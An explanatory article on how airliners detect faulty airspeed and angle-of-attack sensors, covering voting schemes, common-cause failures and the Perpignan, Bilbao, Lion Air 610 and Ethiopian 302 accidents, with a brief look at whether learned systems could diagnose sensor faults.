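# Could a learned AI judge which flight sensors to trust? Simple control rules and flexible reasoning in aviation safety

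## How an airliner senses its flight

An airliner's sensors measure its airspeed, its altitude, which way it points and the angle at which air meets its wings. Their readings feed the pilots' displays, the cockpit warnings, the autopilot and, on many modern types, the computers that move the control surfaces. Most airliners have two or three sensors of each important kind. When these disagree, a computer or a pilot has to decide which to believe, and several fatal accidents began with a computer acting on the wrong one. The computers mostly follow short, fixed rules to make this decision. Some engineers now ask whether a learned system, one whose behaviour comes from training on data, could decide better.

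### What the sensors measure

Airspeed and altitude both come from air pressure. A pitot tube, which faces forward into the airflow, measures total pressure: the pressure of the surrounding air plus the extra pressure due to the aircraft's motion. Static ports, small holes in the side of the fuselage, measure the surrounding pressure alone. The airspeed indicator shows the difference between the two, as the FAA's *Flight Instruments*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's handbook for pilots, explains. The altimeter needs only the static pressure, which falls as the aircraft climbs. At low speeds the relation is

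total pressure − static pressure = ½ρV²

where ρ is the density of the air and V the speed through it. At 70 metres per second near sea level (136 knots, a plausible speed for an approach to landing) the difference is about 3,000 pascals, some 3 percent of atmospheric pressure. Cruising airliners need a version of the formula that allows for the compression of the air.

An airliner usually measures its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, with a vane. The vane is a small winglet on the nose that pivots freely to line up with the airflow, like a weathercock. It turns a shaft, and an electrical device measures the rotation. The air-data computer then corrects the result for errors caused by airspeed and attitude (Campbell, 2019, *A Review of Angle-of-Attack Display Research From 1958–2014*).

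Inertial units need no contact with the air. They measure acceleration and rotation, and add these up from a known starting point to obtain attitude, position and groundspeed. Satellite receivers supply position and groundspeed independently. Neither gives airspeed directly, because neither senses the wind. An aircraft with a groundspeed of 450 knots may have an airspeed of 400 knots with a 50-knot tailwind, or 500 knots with a 50-knot headwind.

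Close to the ground, height above the terrain matters more than height above sea level. Radio altimeters measure height above the terrain with low-power signals between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz, a band that ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, says is reserved for them. Automatic landing and warnings of terrain, nearby traffic and windshear all rely on these readings, according to the trade magazine Airways.

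The Airbus A330, for example, has three identical units that each combine an air-data computer with inertial instruments. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) described the aircraft's systems in detail after an accident in 2008. Each unit has its own vane, pitot tube and pair of static ports, and puts out about 30 air-data values and 60 inertial ones. It updates the angle of attack 16 times a second and the pitch angle 50 times. Unit 1 normally feeds the captain's displays and unit 2 the first officer's, with unit 3 as a spare for either. All three feed the computers that move the control surfaces. The units are not quite fully separate, because the aircraft has only two air-temperature probes and one of them serves two units.

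Errors also affect air data and inertial data differently. Almost every air-data value is a new measurement, so an error in one doesn't carry over to later values. Inertial values are running totals, so an error in one remains in those that follow.

A false reading from one sensor can cause errors elsewhere in the aircraft. The Boeing 737 has two vanes, and its avionics use their readings to help calculate other quantities. An engineer quoted in Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) explains that one bad vane can lead to wrong airspeed and altitude on the pilots' displays and wrong inputs to the flight controls.

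### Lift, angle of attack and stall

Angle of attack matters so much because lift depends on it. The usual equation is

L = ½ρV² × S × C<sub>L</sub>

where S is the area of the wing and C<sub>L</sub>, the lift coefficient, depends on the wing's shape and its angle of attack. Lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft at 200 knots has four times the lift it has at 100 knots if nothing else changes. An aircraft that slows down must therefore raise its angle of attack to stay level. This works up to a critical angle, which is 20° for the example wing in the FAA's *Aerodynamics of Flight*. Beyond it the airflow separates from the wing, lift drops quickly and the wing stalls. The cure is to lower the nose.

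Pilots cannot judge the angle of attack from the horizon alone. With wings level and no rising or sinking air, the angle of attack is roughly the pitch angle minus the flight path angle. An aircraft whose nose points 5° up while it descends at 3° meets the air at about 8°. If it descends steeply enough, it can stall with its nose still above the horizon. The ATSB says an A330's angle of attack is typically 2° to 3° in cruise and 1° to 10° across its operations generally.

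Boeing has traditionally warned the pilot of stalls, mainly with the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column as the aircraft nears the critical angle. Airbus relies more on flight envelope protection, automatic control that keeps the aircraft within limits of speed, attitude and angle of attack. In the A330's usual mode, "normal law", the computers push the nose down when the measured angle passes a threshold. After certain failures the system falls back to "alternate law", which lacks that protection, and after further failures to "direct law", in which the control surfaces follow the pilot's stick directly.

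### A control loop and its input

Automatic protections and autopilots rest on control loops. A loop measures a quantity, compares it with a target, moves a control surface to reduce the difference, and starts again, many times a second. In its simplest form,

command = gain × (target − measurement)

where the gain is a fixed number that sets how strongly the loop responds. Real control laws have more terms, but a loop with round numbers is enough here.

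A control loop can hold the angle of attack at 5° by moving the elevator, the surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. If the vane reads 7°, the error is 5 − 7 = −2°. With a gain of 0.5, the command is −1°, which means one degree of elevator in the nose-down direction. The nose drops a little, the vane reads 6°, the command shrinks to −0.5°, and the aircraft settles near its target.

If the vane in the same loop reads 21° too high, it shows 26° when the aircraft is flying at exactly 5°. The error is then −21° and the command is −10.5°, a large nose-down movement when none is needed. The command weakens as the nose falls, but it does not reach zero until the true angle is −16°.

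The formula cannot prevent this because its only outside input is the measured number. A reading of 7° can come from an accurate vane at a true angle of 7° or from the offset vane at a true angle of −14°, and the command is −1° in both cases. For the command to depend on whether the reading is correct, something else has to check the reading before it reaches the loop.

A Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed near Amsterdam in 2009 after two loops worked against each other in this way. The Dutch Safety Board found that the left radio altimeter system showed a height of −8 feet during the approach, and that the autothrottle, which controls engine power, reduced thrust as if the aircraft were about to touch down. Meanwhile, the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the descent path to the runway. Speed fell as the angle of attack rose. Nine people died. Dekker (2023) notes in a human-factors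 report that the crew had no failure flag, warning or light to alert them to the false height. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the Board's report, the Board also blamed air traffic control's handling of the flight and the crew's departures from procedure.

### How sensors fail

The easiest faults to handle are those that a unit detects in itself. On the A330 every value travels with a status label, and the receiving computers can ignore anything with an "invalid" label. But a faulty sensor may go on producing believable numbers, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* points out, and then the label is wrong too. The main kinds of fault are these:

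- Stuck: the reading stops changing. A blocked static port freezes the altimeter at the altitude where the blockage occurred.
- Offset: the reading is wrong by a constant amount. On Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX that crashed in 2018, the left vane read about 21° higher than the right. Fear of Landing's *Lion Air 610* (2020), an aviation blog's summary of the official investigation, describes how a test instrument in the wrong mode could have let such an offset through the repair shop's checks.
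- Drift: the error grows. If ice closes both the pitot tube and its drain hole, the total pressure inside stays fixed while the static pressure falls in a climb. By the formula above, an aircraft that climbs 1,000 feet from near sea level at a steady 136 knots would then show about 200.
- Spike: the reading jumps and returns. On Qantas flight 72, the A330 accident of 2008, one of the three units sent out false angles of attack in brief bursts, with valid labels. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the flight control computers responded by pitching the aircraft down, and at least 119 people were injured.
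- Oscillation or noise: the reading swings or jitters around the true value, for instance when disturbed air shakes a vane.
- Absent or intermittent: the signal disappears, perhaps only at times. The vane sensor that mechanics removed from the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash had a broken wire inside. One of its two outputs worked above 60 °C and failed below.

Several sensors can also fail together. In a common-cause failure, a single event, such as icing, disables sensors that were supposed to be independent. Radio interference could be another cause, since one transmitter on the ground can reach every radio altimeter on an aircraft. In July 2026 the FAA announced a rule that sets new performance requirements for these altimeters, because 5G signals in neighbouring bands could make them inaccurate. *Implementation of real-time moving horizon estimation* (2016) uses a set of simulated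 flights to test cases in which two of three vanes, or two of three airspeed sources, always fail at the same moment.

A checker between the sensors and the loop can make two errors. It can reject a good sensor, which is a false alarm, or accept a bad one, which is a missed fault. Most checkers compare some difference with a threshold, and moving the threshold makes one error less likely and the other more likely. If a checker rejects any vane whose reading differs from the expected value by more than 3°, a gust that briefly causes a 4° difference will make it reject a good vane. Raising the threshold to 8° prevents that false alarm, but the checker will then accept a vane that is wrong by 6°, which is more than an A330's angle of attack in cruise.

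Airspeed is harder still, because wind and sensor faults disturb the same measurements. *Robust Air Data Sensor Fault Diagnosis With Enhanced Fault Sensitivity* (2016) shows that a method that cancelled the wind's effect perfectly would lose all sensitivity to faults.

Missed faults cause the better-known accidents, but false alarms can also reduce safety. If an A330's computers reject enough of their inputs, the aircraft switches to alternate law and loses its protection against high angles of attack. An overly strict checker could therefore remove that protection from an aircraft with no faults.

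### Written rules and learned behaviour

In a rule-based system, people write out the conditions and formulas in advance. For example, the A330's stall warning in normal law sounds when the measured angle of attack passes 23°. An engineer can work out on paper what the rule does at 22.9° or at 90°.

A learned system gets its behaviour from data. Its designers choose a mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. A narrow learned system does one job. The neural network in *Augmented Imagefication* (2022), for example, detects faults in air-data sensors. The researchers took clean data from real and simulated flights, added artificial drift and noise to the airspeed, angle-of-attack and sideslip readings, and trained the network to tell the cases apart without writing it a rule for recognising a drifting vane.

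A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is also a learned system, but it is trained on a huge range of material rather than for a particular aircraft function. Someone could give it the readings, the flight manual and the weather report and ask which sensor is wrong. It might connect facts in ways that no rule-writer had considered. That breadth also makes it hard to list in advance what the model might do.

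Weighing uncertain evidence does not require a learned system. Mykel Kochenderfer, an aerospace researcher at Stanford University, described to the magazine Aerospace America software that treats no sensor as completely reliable. If an airspeed reading goes from 200 knots to 0 within a second, the software assigns a low probability to the new reading and acts accordingly. His team computes the decision strategy on the ground from a mathematical model, which makes it easier to validate before the aircraft flies. Developers can also freeze a neural network before flight so that it always gives the same output for the same input, but an engineer would still have to inspect a great many numbers instead of reading a short condition.

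### Four questions

The case for letting a learned system judge an aircraft's sensors depends on four questions. They are easy to confuse, but a good answer to one does not answer the others.

1. Is the evidence on board sufficient to identify the faulty sensor? Two vanes that read 5° and 26° prove that at least one is wrong, but the pair alone cannot show which. Pitch angle and flight path may decide it. If ice has blocked every pitot tube in the same way, the remaining evidence is much thinner.
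2. Can a learned system use that evidence, in the time available? On Qantas flight 72 two minutes passed between the first false data and the first pitch-down. The command itself lasted less than two seconds.
3. Can anyone show beforehand that it will? The A330's method of handling angle-of-attack data had a flaw that affected the flight path only once in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister type, the A340. Reviews, simulations and tests during development had all missed it, and that was a method whose every step people had written down.
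4. What follows when it errs? A wrong suggestion on a display leaves the pilots free to disagree with it, if they have the time. A wrong value passed to a control loop moves the elevator.

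## When duplicate sensors disagree

The simplest way to check a sensor is to carry a second one of the same kind and compare the readings. A disagreement, like the one between the vanes at 5° and 26°, detects a fault but cannot isolate it, or show which sensor has failed. The safe response is usually to stop using both. Avionics engineer Peter Lemme calls such a design "fail-passive" on his blog, Satcom Guru. The function that needs the angle of attack switches off, so a single fault disables that function but does not move a control surface.

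Switching a function off is safe only if the aircraft can do without it. Bergstra and Burgess (2020), in *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm*, point out that "using both sensors" has no clear meaning until the designers decide which failure they most need to prevent. Their example is MCAS, software on the 737 MAX that moves the nose down when the measured angle of attack is too high. Designers could make it act when either sensor reads too high, or only when both do.

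Suppose each vane independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reading falsely high, and the same chance of missing an angle that really is too high. If either vane can trigger the software, it acts when it shouldn't about 2 times in 1,000 and misses a real danger once in a million. If both vanes must agree before it acts, the two rates are swapped.

### Three sensors and the middle value

A third sensor can break the tie. In majority voting, the computer keeps the readings that agree and discards the odd one out. Middle-value selection is even simpler, because the computer just sorts the three readings and passes on the middle one, without deciding whether any is faulty.

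The table shows an aircraft in cruise at a true angle of attack of about 2.2°. Vane 1 produces a single spike.

| Moment | Vane 1 | Vane 2 | Vane 3 | Average | Middle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.1° | 2.3° | 2.2° | 2.2° | 2.2° |
| Spike | 50.1° | 2.3° | 2.2° | 18.2° | 2.3° |
| After | 2.2° | 2.3° | 2.1° | 2.2° | 2.2° |

The spike moves the average by 16° and the middle value by a tenth of a degree. A spike to −50° would do no more harm, since the middle value would then be 2.2°. With two sound vanes the result can never fall outside the range between their two readings. If the bad reading is the highest, the middle one is a sound reading; the same is true if the bad reading is the lowest; and if the bad reading is itself in the middle, it lies between two sound ones and does little damage. (The A330's computers processed angle of attack by a different method, which let the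 spikes on Qantas flight 72 through.)

Computers often also have a rule for dropping a sensor altogether. On the A330 in that accident, they compared each unit's angle of attack with the middle value and ignored the unit's air data if the two differed by more than a set limit for over one second. That leaves two sensors, and if those later disagree, the computers can again detect a fault but not identify which sensor has it. According to Airbus, the autopilot on its aircraft without a recent upgrade needs at least two consistent sources of airspeed and disconnects when two of the three units are lost. The upgrade adds an airspeed estimate based mainly on angle of attack, load factor and weight.

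Aircraft makers have chosen different numbers of sensors. Early 737s had one vane, and the BAC 1-11, a British jet of the 1960s, had four. Modern Boeings have generally had two and Airbuses three, a difference that Satcom Guru traces to Airbus's early decision to build in flight envelope protection. A stall warning can have separate left and right systems, each with its own vane, but a function that takes over the elevator needs one agreed value.

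### Why independence matters

The case for three sensors rests on the assumption that two of them will rarely fail together. Suppose that each vane has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fault in any hour of flight, a figure chosen only for illustration. Three vanes form three possible pairs, so if faults are independent, the chance that two occur in the same hour is about

3 × (1/100,000)² = 3 in 10 billion.

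Now suppose that 1 percent of faults come from a cause that affects all the vanes at once. The chance of a joint failure is then at least

1% × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 million,

which is over 300 times higher. The independent pairs hardly matter any more. For common causes to add no more risk than the independent pairs do, they would have to account for fewer than about 1 in 33,000 faults.

More reliable sensors also help less than one might expect. If engineers make each vane ten times more reliable but 1 percent of the remaining faults have a common cause, the risk of two independent faults falls a hundredfold, while the risk from common causes falls only tenfold. Adding a fourth or fifth vane of the same design does not protect against a cause that affects every vane.

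Common causes of this kind have occurred repeatedly. Ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes of Air France flight 447 in 2009. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2012-0236R1* (2012), a mandatory order from the European aviation regulator, describes vanes that left the factory with machining oil inside them. The oil thickened in the cold at cruising altitude and slowed the vanes or reduced their movement. This could affect several vanes on the same aircraft. Airbus discovered the problem on test flights of two new aircraft.

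The same directive also describes a fix that may itself have become a common cause of failure. In November 2012 EASA had ordered airlines to fit new conical plates around the vanes of the A320 family, to protect them from ice crystals. Then every vane on an A330 with similar plates jammed during a climb, so voting among the vanes could not have helped the crew. The autopilot disconnected, and the protection against high angles of attack became active as the aircraft sped up. EASA suspected that the plates had contributed and withdrew the requirement in December, less than a month after it took effect.

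The calculation also assumes that someone finds the first fault before the second arises. EASA (2025) reports that Airbus's technical website carried incorrect drawings for the A330 and A340 from 2008 to January 2024. Maintenance based on them could leave a vane's wrong data undetected, and if another vane then had a problem, this could reduce control of the aircraft. If one vane's fault stays hidden for 1,000 flight hours, the illustrative rate above gives about a 2 percent chance that one of the other two fails in that time.

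### Perpignan, 2008

On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, in southern France, killing all seven people on board. The flight was meant to check the aircraft's systems before XL Airways Germany returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand, according to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau.

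According to Albright (2016), who reprints long passages from the bureau's final report, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft three days before the flight without covering its vanes, and water got inside the bodies of vanes 1 and 2. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the A320 heats the outer part of each vane but not the inside of the sensor body. The water froze at about 32,000 feet. Within two minutes both vanes had stopped moving, one at 4.2° and the other at 3.8°.

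Those angles were normal for cruise, so the frozen vanes' readings were roughly correct at first. The crew received no warning. About 40 minutes later they began a check in which the pilot slows the aircraft until the angle-of-attack protection acts. The computers should have applied full thrust and prevented the wing from reaching its stalling angle. But the readings stayed at about 4° whatever the true angle was, so the protection never triggered.

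The frozen vanes also made the minimum speeds on the pilots' displays wrong. In level flight, lift has to equal weight, so a computer can use the aircraft's present speed and angle of attack to calculate the speed at which it will reach a limiting angle. If the measured angle never changes, the calculated speed is always the same fraction of the present speed. With a fraction of 0.7, for example, the display would show a limit of 140 knots when the aircraft was flying at 200 knots, and 70 knots when it was flying at 100. The investigators found that the displayed limits were too low and fell in proportion to the airspeed, as this calculation predicts.

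Vane 3 was still working. The stall warning sounded at close to the correct angle of attack, at 99 knots with the nose 18.6° above the horizon. The aircraft therefore had a good measurement, but, as Satcom Guru puts it, the two faulty vanes had outvoted it.

Another clue came from two figures for the aircraft's weight. One set of computers estimated it from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The figures differed enough to trigger a "CHECK GW" (gross weight) message on a cockpit screen. The crew did not notice the message, which contained no reference to the vanes.

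The crash had other causes besides the vote. The crew had no specific training for check flights and improvised this one at about 3,000 feet, although Airbus's manual specifies 14,000 feet for the check. As the aircraft slowed, the automatic trim moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to its full nose-up position. When the captain applied full power after the stall warning, the engines pushed the nose up further, and he could not hold it down with the stick. The automatic trim had stopped working by then, and nobody turned the trim wheel by hand. The recordings end 62 seconds after the first stall warning. The two frozen vanes would probably have done no harm on an ordinary flight, since airliners rarely fly so close to a stall.

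### Bilbao, 2014

Six years later, a similar fault had the opposite effect and triggered the protection when the crew did not need it. An Airbus A321 with 109 people on board took off from Bilbao in rain on 5 November 2014. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, says that vanes 1 and 2 stopped at 4.2° and 4.6° during the climb.

The angle at which the protection starts to act, which Airbus calls Alpha Prot, falls as the Mach number (the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) rises. At Mach 0.675 it was 4.2°, and the computers' measured angle was already stuck at 4.5°. With the autopilot on, the protection takes over only when the measured angle is 1° above Alpha Prot, so it did not act until the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot. The nose then went down immediately.

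A control loop with an offset sensor still settles at some angle, because the reading changes as the aircraft moves, but a frozen vane gives the same reading however far the nose drops. As the A321 descended it gained speed, which lowered the threshold, so the frozen reading exceeded it by more. The pilots could resist by pulling the stick back, which raises the target angle. But the highest angle pilots can demand also falls as speed increases. Once it drops below the frozen reading, even full back stick cannot stop the nose-down command.

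The A321 did not reach that point. It was descending at about 4,000 feet per minute when the captain took over and pulled the stick fully back. He levelled off near 27,000 feet, about 4,000 feet lower than before the descent. The crew then had to keep the stick more than halfway back to hold their altitude.

During the descent the computers had rejected vane 3, the only one working correctly. The A321's rule compares each vane's reading with the average of all three, and rejects the vane's air-data unit if the gap is too large. Two faulty vanes with similar readings pull the average towards them, so the correct reading is the furthest from it. If vane 3 had read a correct 1.4°, for instance, the average would have been 3.4°, which is 0.8° and 1.2° from the frozen vanes' readings and 2.0° from the correct one.

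The computers' mistake also misled people. The aircraft's fault system reported a problem with vane 3, and technicians on the ground messaged the crew, suggesting they switch off air-data unit 3 if necessary. The crew did so at 8:36, saw no change, and switched it on again. At 8:52 the technicians wrote that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen, judging by the angle-of-attack values. The crew switched off unit 2 at 8:59, about 55 minutes after the nose first dropped. The computers had already rejected unit 3, so only one unit remained and the system fell back to alternate law. This removed the protection, and the crew could release the stick. The aircraft landed safely.

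The technicians had worked out from the values on board which vanes were probably wrong. The aircraft had automatically sent a message with all three angles at 8:11. The diagnosis came about 40 minutes later, when the flight was already stable, and this method could not have produced it in the first minute.

### What Airbus and the regulators changed

Seven months before the Bilbao flight, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2014) had already described how two or three vanes blocked at the same angle could force an A330 or A340 into a pitch-down that the pilots might be unable to stop. In December 2014 Airbus gave A320-family crews an emergency procedure for switching off two of the three air-data units, which puts the aircraft in alternate law. EASA made the procedure compulsory the next day. Pilots who follow it do not need to know which vanes have frozen, but they lose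 the protection for the rest of the flight.

Airbus and EASA then tried to remove the common cause. The FAA's emergency rule, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes*, attributes the jammed vanes to water that froze under part of the vane, although the manufacturer had examined the A321's sensors and found no contamination or defect. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2015-0135R3* (2018) requires airlines to replace several older types of vane with a newer one designed to cope better with heavy rain, but still allows one older type in the third, standby position. This mixture of designs offers only limited protection, because the two main vanes are still of the same make and two vanes are enough to outvote the third.

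The third change was to the software. In 2016 the FAA ordered new flight-control software for the whole A320 family to better detect blocked vanes, including several blocked at once. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2017-0246R1* (2018) says that the first improved software for the A330 still failed to detect some blockages, so EASA required a further version. The FAA (2019) ordered another upgrade for the A320 family after reports of multiple blockages.

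The Perpignan investigation had also found that when suppliers tested the vanes for watertightness, they mounted them differently from the way they sit on the aircraft. Satcom Guru quotes the French investigators' finding that this did not contribute to the accident but was a "safety loophole". The investigators recommended that EASA require tests under realistic installation conditions.

### The case for voting

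Airbus and the regulators kept duplicate sensors after both accidents, for good reasons. Most faults affect only one sensor. Under the illustrative figures above, with 1 percent of faults sharing a cause, an aircraft with three vanes would have about 300 single faults for every joint failure. Voting handles the single faults correctly whatever their cause, including causes no engineer has thought of. It needs no examples of past failures and no model of how the aircraft flies.

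Finding the middle of three sensor readings takes at most three comparisons, so the computer can respond to a spike as soon as it arrives. Engineers can also state precisely when this method will fail. One bad reading cannot push the result outside the range of the two good ones. Even two bad readings do no harm if one is too high and the other too low, because the good reading is then in the middle. The dangerous case is two errors in the same direction, and engineers can concentrate on preventing that.

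Improving two vanes might still be better than adding a third. Lemme argues on Satcom Guru that a third vane may bring little benefit if each vane already has good fault detection of its own, and that without such detection, a third vane could make the system more complex and less available. Lemme thinks the large offset on the Lion Air aircraft should have shown up before take-off without a comparison with the other vane. Checking each vane separately can also reveal that both are frozen at the same angle, a fault that comparing them can miss.

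## Checking a reading against the rest of the flight

A computer can also check a vane against other flight data. At a known weight, speed and pitch, an airliner can have only a narrow range of angles of attack. If the vane's reading is far outside that range, either the vane or another instrument is wrong.

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with few checks of this kind. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly because of a false reading from one vane.

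### What MCAS was for

As an airliner nears a stall, the pilot should have to pull the control column harder, because the growing force is a warning. The 737 MAX has bigger engines than earlier 737s, and they sit further forward. At high angles of attack, the force did not grow as it should. Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to correct this. It turns the horizontal stabiliser in the nose-down direction so that the pilot has to pull more.

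According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. The pilot could stop it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS commanded nose-down trim again. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back cuts off automatic nose-down trim. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled that cut-off whenever MCAS was active.

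MCAS used one vane because of how the 737 divides work between its two flight control computers. Each computer gets its angle of attack from the vane on its own side, and only one computer at a time can send MCAS commands to the stabiliser. The left computer does this on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternate between flights. The other computer always had the reading from the other vane.

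Boeing and the FAA also had to accept MCAS's dependence on one vane. Mufti and Kahfi (2019), in *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash*, reported that Indonesian investigators told the victims' families that MCAS had been approved on incorrect assumptions. According to the Ethiopian report, the design assumed that pilots would use the trim switches to undo each MCAS command completely.

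### Lion Air flight 610

Mechanics in Denpasar replaced the left vane sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX on 28 October 2018, and the new one read 21° too high. The engineer was supposed to test it by moving the vane through its range and watching the values on a computer. Investigators later tried this test with offsets of 20°, 21° and 33°, and it exposed the fault every time. Fear of Landing reports that the engineer gave investigators photographs as proof of the test, but they showed a different aircraft.

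The fault appeared on the next flight, to Jakarta. The captain's stick shaker vibrated throughout, and MCAS kept lowering the nose until the crew turned off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches. They landed safely. Their written report left out the stick shaker and the switches.

Flight 610 took off from Jakarta at about 6:20 the next morning with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the pilots saw messages that their two airspeed readings, and then their two altitude readings, disagreed. When the flaps came fully up at 6:22:33, MCAS ran for 10 seconds. It moved the stabiliser from 6.1 units to 3.8, on a scale where 0 is fully nose-down and about 4 is neutral. The captain had the flaps extended again, which disabled MCAS, and trimmed the nose back up. At 6:22:48 the left vane read 18° and the right one −3°.

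The flaps came up again at 6:25:27. The pilots could not have known that this mattered, because neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS. Over the next five minutes MCAS commanded nose-down trim 21 times, for one to seven seconds at a time, and the crew trimmed back after every command. The captain held the aircraft near 5,000 feet. The first officer searched for the unreliable airspeed checklist and then read it. The captain also sent for an engineer who was travelling as a passenger.

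At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. The stabiliser stood at 5.4 units when the next command began.

| Local time | Length of MCAS command | Stabiliser afterwards | First officer's nose-up trim in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 units | 1 second |
| 6:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 units | 5 seconds |
| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 2 seconds |
| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 2 seconds |
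| 6:31:53 | Until the recording ended | – | – |

The first officer mostly trimmed for shorter periods than the captain had, and the stabiliser moved further nose-down with each command. After the fourth command, he was pulling the column with 93 pounds of force. The aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute when it hit the sea.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. Both vanes worked normally during the take-off roll. At 8:38:44, just after lift-off, the left vane's reading dipped to 11.1°, rose to 35.7°, and then reached 74.5° within three quarters of a second. The right vane never read more than 15.3°. The left stick shaker started, and four seconds later a caution light came on because the left vane's heater had lost its current.

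The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, and on the third attempt it stayed on for 32 seconds. The false angle had raised the calculated minimum speed above the aircraft's actual speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to go faster. The bad reading was thus already affecting the flight path before MCAS activated. The autopilot disconnected at 8:39:56, and the flaps reached the up position four seconds later.

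| Local time | MCAS command | Stabiliser | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:40:00 | 9 seconds | From 4.6 to 2.1 units | Pulled with about 90 pounds, then trimmed up for 2 seconds, to 2.3 units |
| 8:40:22 | About 7 seconds | Back at 2.3 units after the crew's trim | Trimmed up for 9 seconds, then used the cutout switches |
| 8:40:43 | No effect | 2.3 units | Had already cut off the motor |
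| 8:43:21 | 5 seconds | From 2.3 to 1.0 units | Had turned the motor on again; pulled the column |

The first officer had suggested the cutout switches, which stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser at 2.3 units, well below the 5.6 units set for take-off. The crew had to hold the nose up with an average force of 94 pounds. The first officer tried to turn the trim wheel by hand and said it was not working.

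Meanwhile the aircraft was accelerating. A computer had detected that the left and right airspeeds differed and had stopped sending valid commands to the autothrottle, but it produced no explicit alert. The engines stayed near take-off thrust, and the right-hand airspeed passed the 340-knot limit and reached 360 to 375 knots. Air loads on the stabiliser grow with speed, which makes the trim wheel harder to turn.

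At about 8:43:11 the crew turned the electric motor back on and briefly trimmed the nose up twice. Ten seconds later MCAS began a nose-down command. The nose fell from 0.5° above the horizon to 7.8° below it in 3.5 seconds, and the recordings ended 23 seconds after the command began.

Investigators disagree about the causes. The Ethiopian report gives the activation of MCAS as the sole probable cause, according to Flightradar24. According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wanted to add the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and thrust. The board also believed that a foreign object had struck the vane. The Ethiopian investigators instead cited earlier electrical and flight-control faults on the aircraft, which a bird strike could not explain. In its comments of December 2022, the board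 also objected that the report paid too little attention to human performance, and in January the NTSB (2023) published further comments raising concerns about several findings. Neither side disputes that the left vane's reading was false or that MCAS acted on it.

### What a sensor check would have changed

Comparing the two vanes would have kept MCAS off on both flights. Their readings differed by 21° on the Lion Air aircraft and by 49° to 59° on the Ethiopian one. Boeing had specified an "AOA DISAGREE" message for pilots when the vanes differed by 10° for 10 seconds, but the software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about 20 percent of airlines had chosen. Boeing discovered this mistake in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. The message would have been of limited help, because its checklist at the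 time called for no action by the crew.

With MCAS disabled, the pilots would still have had to deal with the stick shaker, the false airspeed and the false altitude. The previous day's Lion Air crew handled all three and landed, so the aircraft was probably flyable without MCAS, though difficult to fly.

A separate problem was that MCAS could repeat its command. On flight 610 the crew recovered from the first command, the longest, and then from 21 more. A function that acted only once on a bad reading would have been much less dangerous. Pilots also did not always undo each command completely, as had been assumed. On the Ethiopian flight the first command moved the stabiliser by 2.5 units, and the captain reversed only 0.2 of that.

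The secrecy around MCAS mattered more in the first accident than in the second. By March 2019, the Ethiopian aircraft's flight manual included a warning about repeated nose-down trim, added after the Lion Air crash. The crew used the cutout switches to stop MCAS 38 seconds after its first command, but the effects of the nose-down trim it had already applied remained, and they later lost control.

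Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* notes that the Indonesian report lists reliance on a single sensor as one of nine contributing factors. Boeing changed both how MCAS uses the sensors and how much control it has over the aircraft. The revised MCAS turns on only if both angle-of-attack vanes agree, acts only once in response to a false angle, and is limited so that the pilots can override it with the control column.

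### Range, rate and phase of flight

The 737 MAX had monitors for its vanes, but they mainly checked for electrical faults. The air-data unit rejected a signal if it had no voltage or the wrong strength, or if the angle was beyond the vane's mechanical stops. The reading of 74.5° passed these checks. If the vane's heater failed, the unit stored a fault code and kept using the vane.

On the Ethiopian flight, a computer also compared the pitch guidance on the two pilots' displays while the plane was below 400 feet. It found a disagreement and removed the guidance from both displays. Above 400 feet, the computer stopped making the comparison and the guidance came back.

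The false readings also produced impossible results elsewhere. The stall-warning computer uses angle of attack to calculate a minimum safe speed. On the Ethiopian aircraft, this minimum rose above the maximum permitted speed, but no alert followed. On the Lion Air captain's display, the low-speed and high-speed warning bands met. A single rule requiring the minimum speed to be lower than the maximum would have shown that something was wrong, but would not have identified the vane as the cause.

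The simplest monitor checks whether a reading falls within a set range. If it accepts angles up to 25°, it rejects the Ethiopian vane's 74.5° but passes the Lion Air vane's 18°.

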